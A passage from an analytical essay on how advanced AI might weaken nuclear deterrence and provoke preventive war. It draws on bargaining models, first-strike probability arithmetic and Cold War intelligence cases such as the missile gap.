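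Cutting off a country's leaders from their nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure its missiles would launch even if its leaders were dead.

### Shooting down the missiles

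Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike, but at present it could stop only a very small attack. Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors able to protect the country, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, and a single submarine could carry many times that number. Assuming the interceptors' chances were independent, it would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead and about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11.

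In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner notes that Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 Iranian drones and missiles in 2024. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would still let three through. Long-range missiles are also faster than the weapons Iran used, and the defender would have to protect a much larger territory than Israel's.

AI could predict the paths of incoming missiles, help tell warheads from decoys, and design cheaper interceptors. It would still have to learn what enemy decoys look like, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals could alter their missile tests to mislead it.

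The defence would also need far more interceptors. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 in orbit, most of which would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. They might be affordable if AI did most of the design and office work. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can cheaply overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage.

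That would be a hundredfold fall in cost, and the tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, so costs would fall only two- to threefold if AI did all of this work for nothing. Manufacturing and parts would also have to get much cheaper, which Pimpale expects because design and testing account for much of the price of specialised parts. A rival a few months behind in AI could soon make many of the same savings on its missiles.

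The rival could also add decoys or build missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, partly because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities.

### The chance of destroying everything

An attack that destroys nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons can still fail. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is then the chance of destroying one, raised to the 100th power.

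| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

If a defender has 100 launchers and each attack succeeds or fails independently, a 99 per cent chance against each launcher gives the attacker only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. For a 99 per cent chance of total success, the attacker would need about a 99.99 per cent chance against each. If the defender doubles the number of launchers to 200, a 99 per cent chance against each gives the attacker only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all.

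In practice, the launchers' chances of survival are linked, which can help the attacker. If all 100 receive their orders through the same radio network, one cyberattack might disable them all. An attack with a 99 per cent chance of working would then have a 99 per cent chance of total success, compared with 37 per cent if each launcher had to be disabled independently. But if it failed, the attacker would face 100 launchers instead of one or two. States reduce the risk of losing every launcher at once by keeping different types of weapon and separate communication systems.

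A shared weakness on the attacker's side has the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher when its tracking software works, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has a decoy that fools the software. The chance of destroying them all falls from 99 to at most about 89 per cent. If the decoy works, dozens of launchers might survive.

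The attacker may also be unable to tell reliably whether the risk of such a failure is 10 per cent or 50. It can test a missile, but it cannot rehearse a simultaneous attack on another country's submarines, launchers and command posts. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance that thousands of uncertain steps would all work when nobody has tried them together. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were, when an error could kill millions of Americans.

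### What superintelligence might change

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome these obstacles. He expects better sensors to find even today's quietest submarines, and suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and find and sabotage its nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more cautious. It lists a "transparent ocean", the ability to find every mobile launcher, and an effective missile shield as capabilities that AI might make possible, along with weapons that nobody can yet foresee.

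*Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains why Geist doubts that any computer could reliably see everything on a battlefield. Some of the information will be wrong, because sensors break and enemies lie. The computer needs a theory about which data to ignore, and it has to test that theory on data that may also be wrong.

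Geist also argues that extra data can make the problem too large to solve in time. If radar detects 30 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations. With 60 vehicles, there are about a billion billion. Each new sensor can rule out some combinations, but it also adds information that the computer has to reconcile with the rest.

As Lin points out, this result applies to the worst cases, and ordinary battlefields may be easier. Software can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing than checking every combination. An approximate answer could be very useful to a general who wants to destroy most of an enemy's tanks, but it is less useful to an attacker who must not miss a single submarine, especially when the defender is trying to create the worst case.

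The defender can also use AI to test decoys against its own launchers and submarines, which it knows much better than the attacker does. Lin notes that past advances in detection and defence led to effective responses. When radar made bombers visible, for example, air forces began to jam it and fly low.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure who is right. They accept that AI might find a way to disable nuclear arsenals, but point out that the weapons rely on fairly old and simple technology and are not connected to networks that an outsider could hack. Aschenbrenner does not explain how his tiny drones would get enough power, cross thousands of kilometres or break into a silo. Fearon objects that arguments about superintelligence can go on endlessly, because anyone can answer each countermeasure by imagining another ability, such as brainwashing the officers who control the weapons.

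Some of the sceptics' countermeasures are also hypothetical so far, and a superintelligent attacker might anticipate them. Real examples can support either side. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers at airfields. Fearon and Winter-Levy cite this as evidence that a state could get nuclear weapons past a missile shield, but it is also evidence that an attacker could secretly place weapons close to part of a nuclear force.

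While both sides remain this uncertain, the defender has the advantage. An attacker needs to be almost sure that its plan would work, so the defender only has to create doubt.

### Temporary windows

Countermeasures protect a state only once they are in place. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives one state new military capabilities faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, there could be a "window of vulnerability", during which the leader could attack with a much better chance of success than before or afterwards. The length of the window is:

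window = n + c − f

- n is the time before the rival notices the new capability.
- c is the time the rival then needs to counter it.
- f is the leader's fielding lag.

All three times are in months, with n and f counted from the breakthrough. Suppose new software lets a state find mobile launchers in images that its satellites already collect. The state needs three months to put the software into service, while its rival takes a year to find out and another six months to build decoys. The window lasts 15 months (12 + 6 − 3). If the breakthrough instead requires thousands of new satellites, the leader might need five years to launch them all. A rival that notices after one year and needs three more to respond would be ready a year before the satellites are all in orbit.

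A sudden advance is most dangerous when it improves the use of sensors and weapons that a state already has. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not see such a change, but would notice if a state filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile shield. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm a rival. That is much longer than an intelligence explosion would take in the fastest forecasts, but a defender can take even longer to respond. Building the first Columbia-class submarine, for example, takes 11 years.

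Some countermeasures would be available much sooner. The times in the table are rough.

| What the defender has to protect | Days or weeks | Months or a few years | Often a decade or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Send more to sea | Decoys, jammers and guarded home waters | Quieter submarines |
| Mobile launchers | Scatter them and cover roads with netting | Decoy vehicles and tunnels | New types of launcher |
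| Command and control | Let more commanders order a launch | Separate networks and backup radios | New deep bunkers |
| Missiles in flight | Prepare to fire more at once | More missiles and decoys | New delivery systems, such as Poseidon |

A defender that knows about the danger can usually respond within weeks, for example by sending more submarines to sea or scattering its launchers. A sudden advance alone would therefore probably not leave it vulnerable for long. A secret advance could, because the defender would have no reason to take these steps. But the leading state would have to reveal its advantage to make demands, and the defender could then start on countermeasures.

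The leader would also need to be able to defeat all of its rival's nuclear forces during the same period. A way to find every submarine would be a grave threat to Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, but Russia would still have its missiles in silos and on mobile launchers.

The closest historical case is the American threat to Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War, which lasted for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 also found that new missiles might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines harder to track, which suggests that a government may fail to fix such a weakness even when its survival is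 at stake.

The United States did not attack, however. Winter-Levy says its tracking of submarines was never good enough for a disarming strike, and American leaders had many other reasons not to start a nuclear war, including the number of people it would kill. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. This might make leaders more willing to consider an attack, but it would not make them any surer that they had found every submarine.

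### When deterrence only weakens

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. CSIS notes that stable deterrence also depends on neither side having an incentive to strike first. If better tracking cut the number of warheads a state would have left after an attack from 300 to five, the state could still retaliate, but its rival would have far more to gain from attacking first.

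Experts disagree about how much that gain matters. Winter-Levy describes the classic view, common among academics, that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that no sane leader would risk it. Supporters of *damage limitation*, which has long been American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think American threats are more credible if the United States can destroy most of a rival's weapons. If AI increases the share that a first strike could destroy, a government that believes in damage limitation might take bigger risks in a confrontation.

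The weaker state would probably try to restore its deterrent. To have ten launchers left after an attack, it would need 20 if the attacker could destroy half its force, 100 if the attacker could destroy 90 per cent, and 1,000 if the attacker could destroy 99 per cent. The attacker may then want more weapons to target the extra launchers.

Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways of delivering nuclear weapons, so that a single breakthrough would be less likely to stop them all. They warn, however, that this could start a dangerous arms race. The United States has already developed some delivery methods that it chose not to deploy.

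The fastest ways to protect a deterrent also tend to increase the risk of an accident. A state might plan to launch on warning, which gives it only minutes to recognise a false alarm. If it fears that drones could kill its president, it might let more officers order a nuclear attack, and any of them could make a mistake or act without permission. Mobile launchers crash more often when driven faster, and submarines that communicate less are harder to recall.

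Goldstein and Salib describe even more extreme possibilities. A state could build a system that launched its missiles automatically unless somebody regularly sent a coded message to stop it. It could also hide a large stock of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate them there if another country tried to destroy it. The smoke and dust might cool the planet, and no missile defence could protect the attacker from this. Neither system would require AI, and a government might resort to one merely because it believed a rival's AI was about to make its other weapons useless.

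## Why an expected jump could lead to preventive war

A state that fears for its deterrent could also attack before its rival's AI improves. Both sides lose by fighting, so they have a reason to bargain instead. If two governments agree that one of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, they could divide whatever is in dispute about 80 to 20 and save the lives and money. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from this argument but concludes that there is still a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because the stronger side could not be trusted to keep to the deal.

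### A promise nobody can enforce

The essay takes its reasoning from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which explains preventive war by the commitment problem. A declining state may fight while its chances are still good, because it cannot rely on its rival's promises.

Preventive war can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an invasion. A government with far better AI could frighten its rivals in the same way without planning to attack anyone, because it could dictate terms on trade, borders or Taiwan.

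In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. He does not claim that this problem alone caused the First World War. Early in the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear of a stronger Russia made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

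States keep many promises, often because they will have to deal with each other again. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, points out that a large enough lead in AI would remove this reason to keep them. A state that could take control of the world would have nobody left to punish it for breaking its promises.

### When attacking pays

Fearon also worked out how large an expected decline has to be before war becomes the better choice. Each year in his model, two states divide something of fixed value, such as influence over a region. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war gets everything from then on.

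- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- s is how much that chance will fall by next year.
- c is what the war costs the declining state per year, as a share of what is at stake.
- δ is how much it values next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 per cent as much as the same gain now. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in the growth equation.)

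War now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. Dividing by 1 − δ adds up all the future years.

If it waits, the most it can get this year is everything in dispute, which is worth 1. From next year, the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war, and that is what the declining state could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(p − s − c)/(1 − δ). War is worth more than this when:

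s > (1 − δ)(1 + c − p)/δ

If p is 0.5, c is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.07. The table gives the value of each choice, where 1 means having everything in dispute for one year.

| Chance of winning next year | War now | Waiting, at best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace is possible |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.7 | War |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.9 | War |

The state attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.2 within a year, but never attacks if the same fall is spread over six years, because each yearly drop of 0.05 is below the threshold.

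The threshold limits how fast power can shift. If the two sides bargain every month instead of every year, the threshold is about 0.005 a month, which is still roughly 0.06 a year. The fielding lag therefore affects the risk of preventive war. If a breakthrough reaches the armed forces over six years, as new ships and missiles enter service, the rival may never have a good moment to attack, but new software for existing sensors could cause the whole shift in one year.

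Even below the threshold, peace requires large concessions. In the first row of the table, the rising state has to give its rival at least 85 per cent of everything in dispute this year. If it offers only 40 per cent, which would be enough if power were not shifting, waiting is worth 3.55 to the rival, so the rival attacks. A government that expects to dominate its rival soon may find it very hard to justify such large concessions to its public.

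The rule's second condition is that war now must be worth more than one year of having everything, which the rising state can always offer. In symbols, p − c must be greater than 1 − δ. If c is larger than p, war is worth less than nothing, so even giving in completely is better. The prospect of nuclear retaliation may be enough to make c that large.

### Who keeps the savings from peace

These numbers depend heavily on how the two states bargain. The simple rule assumes the rising state makes all the offers and keeps everything both sides save by not fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyzes a version in which the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings.

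If war destroys 20 per cent of what is at stake, it costs each side 0.1 at even odds, the same as before. But in Powell's version, the threshold is a decline of about 0.33 in a state's chance of winning. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in one year would no longer be enough on its own to cause a war, though a fall to 0.1 would. For declines between 0.07 and 0.33, war depends on whether the rising state would let its rival keep enough of what is saved by not fighting.

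Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one round than the two sides would save by staying at peace. He shows that the same result also explains pre-emptive attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its enemy, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

The same problem can arise when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Powell finds that states can avoid war if each concession shifts power only slightly, but may fight if a single concession would cause a jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might.

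A state might tolerate giving up a tenth of its chips if this slowed its AI research by about a tenth. The same concession would be much harder to accept if it left only the rival with enough chips for a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research.

Powell also describes how states may fight without any sudden shift in power, because deterring a rival forever is too expensive. Suppose a state holds half of what is in dispute, worth 0.5 a year, but has to spend 0.15 a year to keep up with its rival. That leaves it with 0.35 a year, less than the 0.4 from war in the earlier example. A long and expensive AI race could likewise make war more attractive to a government, even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

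A rising state might avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let others gain some too. Bas and Coe doubt that this would work for an important new weapon, because the rising state would have to give up so much in advance that it might endanger itself, and the weapon would still shift the balance when it arrived.

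### Uncertain arrival

Fearon's model assumes that everyone knows when the shift will come. With AI nobody does, so governments would have to act on probabilities, as they do in Bas and Coe's model. If a rival's breakthrough would cut a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, the simple rule favours attack once the state puts the chance of a breakthrough within a year above about 22 per cent, so at 10 per cent it would wait.

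A government that thinks superintelligence is 20 years away has little reason to attack over it now, but one impressive new model might change that estimate within weeks, long before anyone had used the model to build a weapon. Because governments would be acting on forecasts, they could go to war over a breakthrough that never comes, or remain at peace until one that nobody expected.

The shift also has to last, which seems to make war over AI less likely because followers have usually caught up within months. Suppose a state's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 next year and return to 0.5 the year after. Even if the state gets nothing next year, waiting can be worth about 4.2, slightly more than war.

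But the leader can do the same calculation. At the height of its lead, it has a 0.8 chance of winning and knows that this will soon fall to 0.5. If war lowers its payoff by 0.1 a year too, fighting is worth 7 and waiting at most 6.4, so it attacks. A rival that foresees this can expect only 1.9 from waiting and therefore attacks first. Bas and Coe similarly find that wars can start before either side has the new weapon if both expect a war once one of them gets it.

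A temporary lead in AI is thus not necessarily safer than a permanent one, because it gives the follower less reason to attack but the leader more. Much depends on whether the follower trusts the leader not to attack while the lead lasts, or expects fear of retaliation to deter it.

Bas and Coe also warn that competition between major powers can cause wars elsewhere. If the United States and China sold advanced military AI to their partners, a regional rival might want to attack before the deliveries arrived.

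### Hidden programmes

Governments sometimes do not know whether a rival has a weapons programme. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains why this matters. New weapons take time to develop, and a state that sees a rival working on them can attack before they are finished. If the work is easy to see and the threat of attack is credible, the rival gains nothing by starting, so it does not try and there is no war. Threatening war to prevent even an enormous shift in power may therefore be quite safe, provided that nobody can prepare the shift in secret.

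Secrecy removes this protection. A state may gamble that its rival won't notice, and the rival may attack on suspicion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its enemy has a secret project that would cut the government's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2. The simple rule would justify an attack, even though there is a 70 per cent chance that the enemy has no such project.

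Both kinds of uncertainty are possible with AI. American and Chinese companies are openly trying to build better AI, so the main doubt is how far they have got, as in Bas and Coe's model. But a secret military project could use ordinary data centres, and a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. A state that had stopped such a project might be unable to prove that it had. The risk of war therefore depends as much on how much rivals can find out about each other's progress as on the progress itself.

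### What states have done

Preventive motives have been common in history. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But many shifts in power have passed peacefully. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) compares twelve shifts among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. Russia accepted its economic decline relative to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s without fighting, but Germany went to war in 1914 over its decline relative to Russia.

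Lee argues that whether a declining state attacks depends on its military strategy. States that expect to wear the enemy down in a long war tend to wait, while those that think they can win quickly, by surprising the enemy and cutting its commanders off from their troops, are much more likely to attack. Such a plan depends on secrecy, so the rising state also tends to underestimate it and offer too little to prevent an attack. Lee finds that his theory fits the large majority of the twelve cases.

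The argument was mostly applied to land warfare, but it extends easily to cyberattacks. A government that believes it can cripple a rival's AI laboratories overnight has a plan that seems to require little time and few resources, but revealing it to negotiate better terms would ruin it.

Cases from the nuclear age are closer parallels, because governments then often worried that a single new weapon would decisively shift the balance of power. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949, which fits the theory if Bas and Coe are right that American leaders expected their nuclear monopoly to last a long time. The other explanations are that American leaders expected heavy losses or had moral objections. Both correspond to a large c, so we cannot tell from this case which part of the theory explains the decision.

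The United States also considered stopping China from getting the bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. An official study had argued that the United States was so much stronger that a few Chinese bombs would barely affect the balance, which corresponds to a small s in the model.

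Israel decided differently in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Levy's *Preventive War* gives this as an example of how a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it carries a rival across an important threshold, above all the nuclear one. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq could not retaliate effectively. But the attack did not end the danger, because Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on an AI project could have a similar result if the survivors moved their work somewhere harder to find.

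Levy's other examples include Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian facility and the 1994 American debate about bombing North Korea's nuclear plants. The United States chose not to attack North Korea, whose artillery could have done terrible damage to Seoul.

Iraq in 2003 is the best example of an attack on a programme that did not exist. Most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States could reasonably attack on suspicion, because it couldn't be sure what Iraq was doing and expected to win easily. They reject the common view that misperception and irrationality caused the war.

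An obvious weakness of this explanation is that a theory of rational choice does not explain why American leaders both underestimated the cost of the war and misjudged the weapons programme. The case still shows that a government can start a preventive war without good evidence that a dangerous shift is coming.

Bas and Coe add a more disputed case. They argue that Egypt's fear of the Israeli nuclear programme helped cause the 1967 Six-Day War, as a few historians had suggested.

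In all these nuclear cases, the states that attacked expected little retaliation, and none of their targets had nuclear weapons. In 1969, the Soviet Union asked American officials how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack. These cases are too few to prove a rule, but they give little support to the idea that the United States or China would readily attack the other over AI.

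### Would states go to war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that an expected jump would lead to preventive war. Nobody has dealt with a superintelligent AI before, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks could destroy an AI programme. Bombing the programme's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. A data centre is a less obvious threat than a missile pointed at a capital, because it might be training a model for an ordinary task such as answering customers' emails.

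Doubts about AI progress may make China less likely than the United States to start a preventive war. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. But he expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, so real evidence of an intelligence explosion might overcome these doubts.

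A state may also expect to catch up within months by stealing its rival's model or training a similar one, which would be less damaging than going to war. This only makes war less likely if the state thinks it has those months, and it might doubt that once its rival's AI began improving faster.

Fear of nuclear escalation is the strongest restraint on preventive war. Nuclear weapons make an attack far more dangerous for the attacker. They also protect a state that falls behind, so it has less to lose by waiting.

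The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage would weaken both restraints, because it would threaten the deterrent itself and raise the stakes. In the model, c is the damage from a war divided by the value of what is in dispute. Suppose a war would do 5 units of damage a year. If the dispute is over an island worth 1 unit, c is 5 and no attack could be worthwhile. If a government thinks it is about to lose control of its own country, and values that control at 50 units, c is only 0.1 for the same war. Many governments would not value their independence so far above the lives of their people, but some might.

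Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. They think states might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Existing disputes could make this more likely. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there would also put the supply of chips for AI at stake.

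A state could try a limited attack, such as sabotage, instead of war. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack does less damage than a war but may have to be repeated, because it only delays the rival. Each attack risks escalation. If each had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, five attacks would have a 23 per cent chance of starting one.

American analysts already discuss physical attacks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) calls on the US government to study ways to stop China if it comes close to reaching AGI first, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. It also recommends that officials weigh the risk that such strikes would lead to a general war. Data centres are vulnerable, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed several that Amazon runs in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A strike on Chinese soil would be far more dangerous because China, unlike those countries,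 is large and has nuclear weapons.

The theory of preventive war is about states in decline, which include a leading country that is about to lose its lead. Such a country also has more to protect. Under the simple rule, a state with a 0.9 chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by little more than 0.02, compared with 0.07 for a state with even odds.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), the most detailed study of the question, sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but the risk is still serious because the war could be nuclear. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack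 to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence also give a rival strong reason to fight before it loses. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If superintelligence would not bring such an advantage, there is much less reason to race. This argument is persuasive as long as the rival sees the danger and could do something about it. A government could still think racing was worth the risk if it expected its rival to stay complacent or to be too afraid of retaliation to act.

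Leaders' beliefs therefore matter a great deal, as Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection. Drawing on the RAND research on preventive attack, the newsletter Import AI argues that experts want governments to understand how powerful AI could become so that they can prepare, but that leaders who are convinced may also be more willing to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, because they would have less time to think when the evidence appeared and might learn of it from their own intelligence agencies in the middle of a crisis.

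## What states can see of a rival's progress, and the danger in a crisis

Intelligence agencies can find a rival's data centres much more easily than they can learn what those data centres are doing. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a site with several hundred thousand chips uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off enough heat to be noticeable from the air.

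Sites of this size are few enough to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this probably misses some in China. To hide 100,000 chips, a state could divide them among 130 one-megawatt sites. These would be hard to tell apart from thousands of ordinary data centres, or from hospitals, hotels and cold stores, which also use power day and night. Splitting up the chips tends to slow training, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are getting better at training this way. A state might also put a large site underground and power it with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers.

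| What a rival wants to know | What it can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing there is | Buildings, power use, heat, chip purchases | Who is using the chips, and for what |
| How good the models are | Released models and published test scores | Models the company keeps to itself |
| How fast research is moving | Papers, hiring, companies' own reports | New algorithms, and how much of the research AI does |
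| What the armed forces can do | Contracts, exercises, speeches | Secret tools, and access to enemy networks that nobody has used yet |

The parts of a rival's progress that a state cannot see matter most in an intelligence explosion driven by software. In Chan and colleagues' example, software becomes about 500 times as efficient in 17 months on the same chips. The data centre would look the same from a satellite afterwards, and its electricity use need not change.

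Released models are also a poor guide to a rival's progress. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some staff think their companies' most powerful models should never be released. A foreign government would need spies or leaks to find out what such models can do.

### The Soviet test of 1949

The first Soviet atomic bomb was much easier to detect. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its air filters. Burr (2009) notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert and that natural events had caused the other 111. This time, further flights collected more samples, which two laboratories analysed separately. The US Navy also found radioactive traces in rainwater, and Britain sent up its own aircraft. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September,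 25 days after it happened.

A nuclear test shows that a state has a bomb, but self-improvement has no comparable event. The share of research done by AI might rise from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent over a year without any of these figures marking the point where the loop begins to sustain itself. That point depends on the returns to research effort, which even the companies can estimate only roughly. The Modern War Institute essay calls this a problem of "threshold observability" and predicts that governments will accept only gradually that a rival has superintelligence. Some senior American officials at first doubted that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, even with radioactive dust as evidence.

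### Missed breakthroughs and imagined ones

On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, a CIA office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for such a test. Burr writes that the office failed to consider the CIA's secret reports that East German factories were making a metal needed for uranium production.

Within weeks of learning of the test, the US Air Force made the opposite mistake, judging that the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even by the end of 1951.

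Governments watching AI could make either mistake, and guarding against one makes the other more likely. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has made a sudden advance, and that certain warning signs appear 90 per cent of the time if it has and 10 per cent if it hasn't. If the signs appear, the chance of a real advance rises to only 32 per cent, but that is above the 22 per cent that was enough to justify an attack in the earlier example of preventive war.

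A second, equally reliable and independent sign would raise the chance to 81 per cent, and failing to find one would lower the chance to 5 per cent. In 1949 the United States could make several such checks within three weeks. A second report of a rival's AI progress might add no evidence because it might only repeat the first rumour.

The best-documented cases of a rival's imagined advance are the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the bomber gap to an air display in 1955. The Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft under repair, assumed that the Soviet Union could have 40.

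The missile gap began with a real achievement. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Until then, American estimates of when the missiles would enter service had been about right. The new estimates were far too high, as Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, shows:

| Soviet force | American estimate | Actual number |
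|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800 (made in 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | Up to 500 (made in 1957) | 4 |
| Intercontinental missiles, mid-1965 | 1,200 (made by the US Air Force in 1960) | 209 |

The error persisted for several reasons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and analysts thought it safer to assume the worst. The US Air Force, which stood to gain money from a Soviet missile threat, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. When Soviet missile tests stopped for a long time in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile was finished and already going into service, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA correctly thought it had run into trouble. A foreign government would face the same puzzle if a leading AI company stopped releasing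 models.

To disprove the missile gap, the United States had to look everywhere a missile might be. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures in August 1960 than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. The Office of the Historian's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961) lowered the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still believed there were about 50, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign that the Soviets had the missiles.

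Neither gap led to war. But after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by 1961 it was well ahead in missiles. This history is better evidence that imagined advances cause arms races than that they cause wars. However, it took about four years to settle who was ahead in missiles, even though missiles are large and stand in fixed places. An imagined lead in algorithms would be harder to disprove, because satellites cannot show that a rival lacks a new one.

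### When both sides expect to win

Two governments that misjudge each other may also fail to find a bargain that both prefer to war. Fearon's 1995 article treats this as a separate cause of war from the commitment problem, because it can happen even if power is not shifting. Suppose each side has its own estimate of its chance of winning (p₁ and p₂), and war would cost them c₁ and c₂, as shares of what is in dispute. Each will accept a deal only if it gets at least its chance of winning minus its costs. No deal can satisfy both when:

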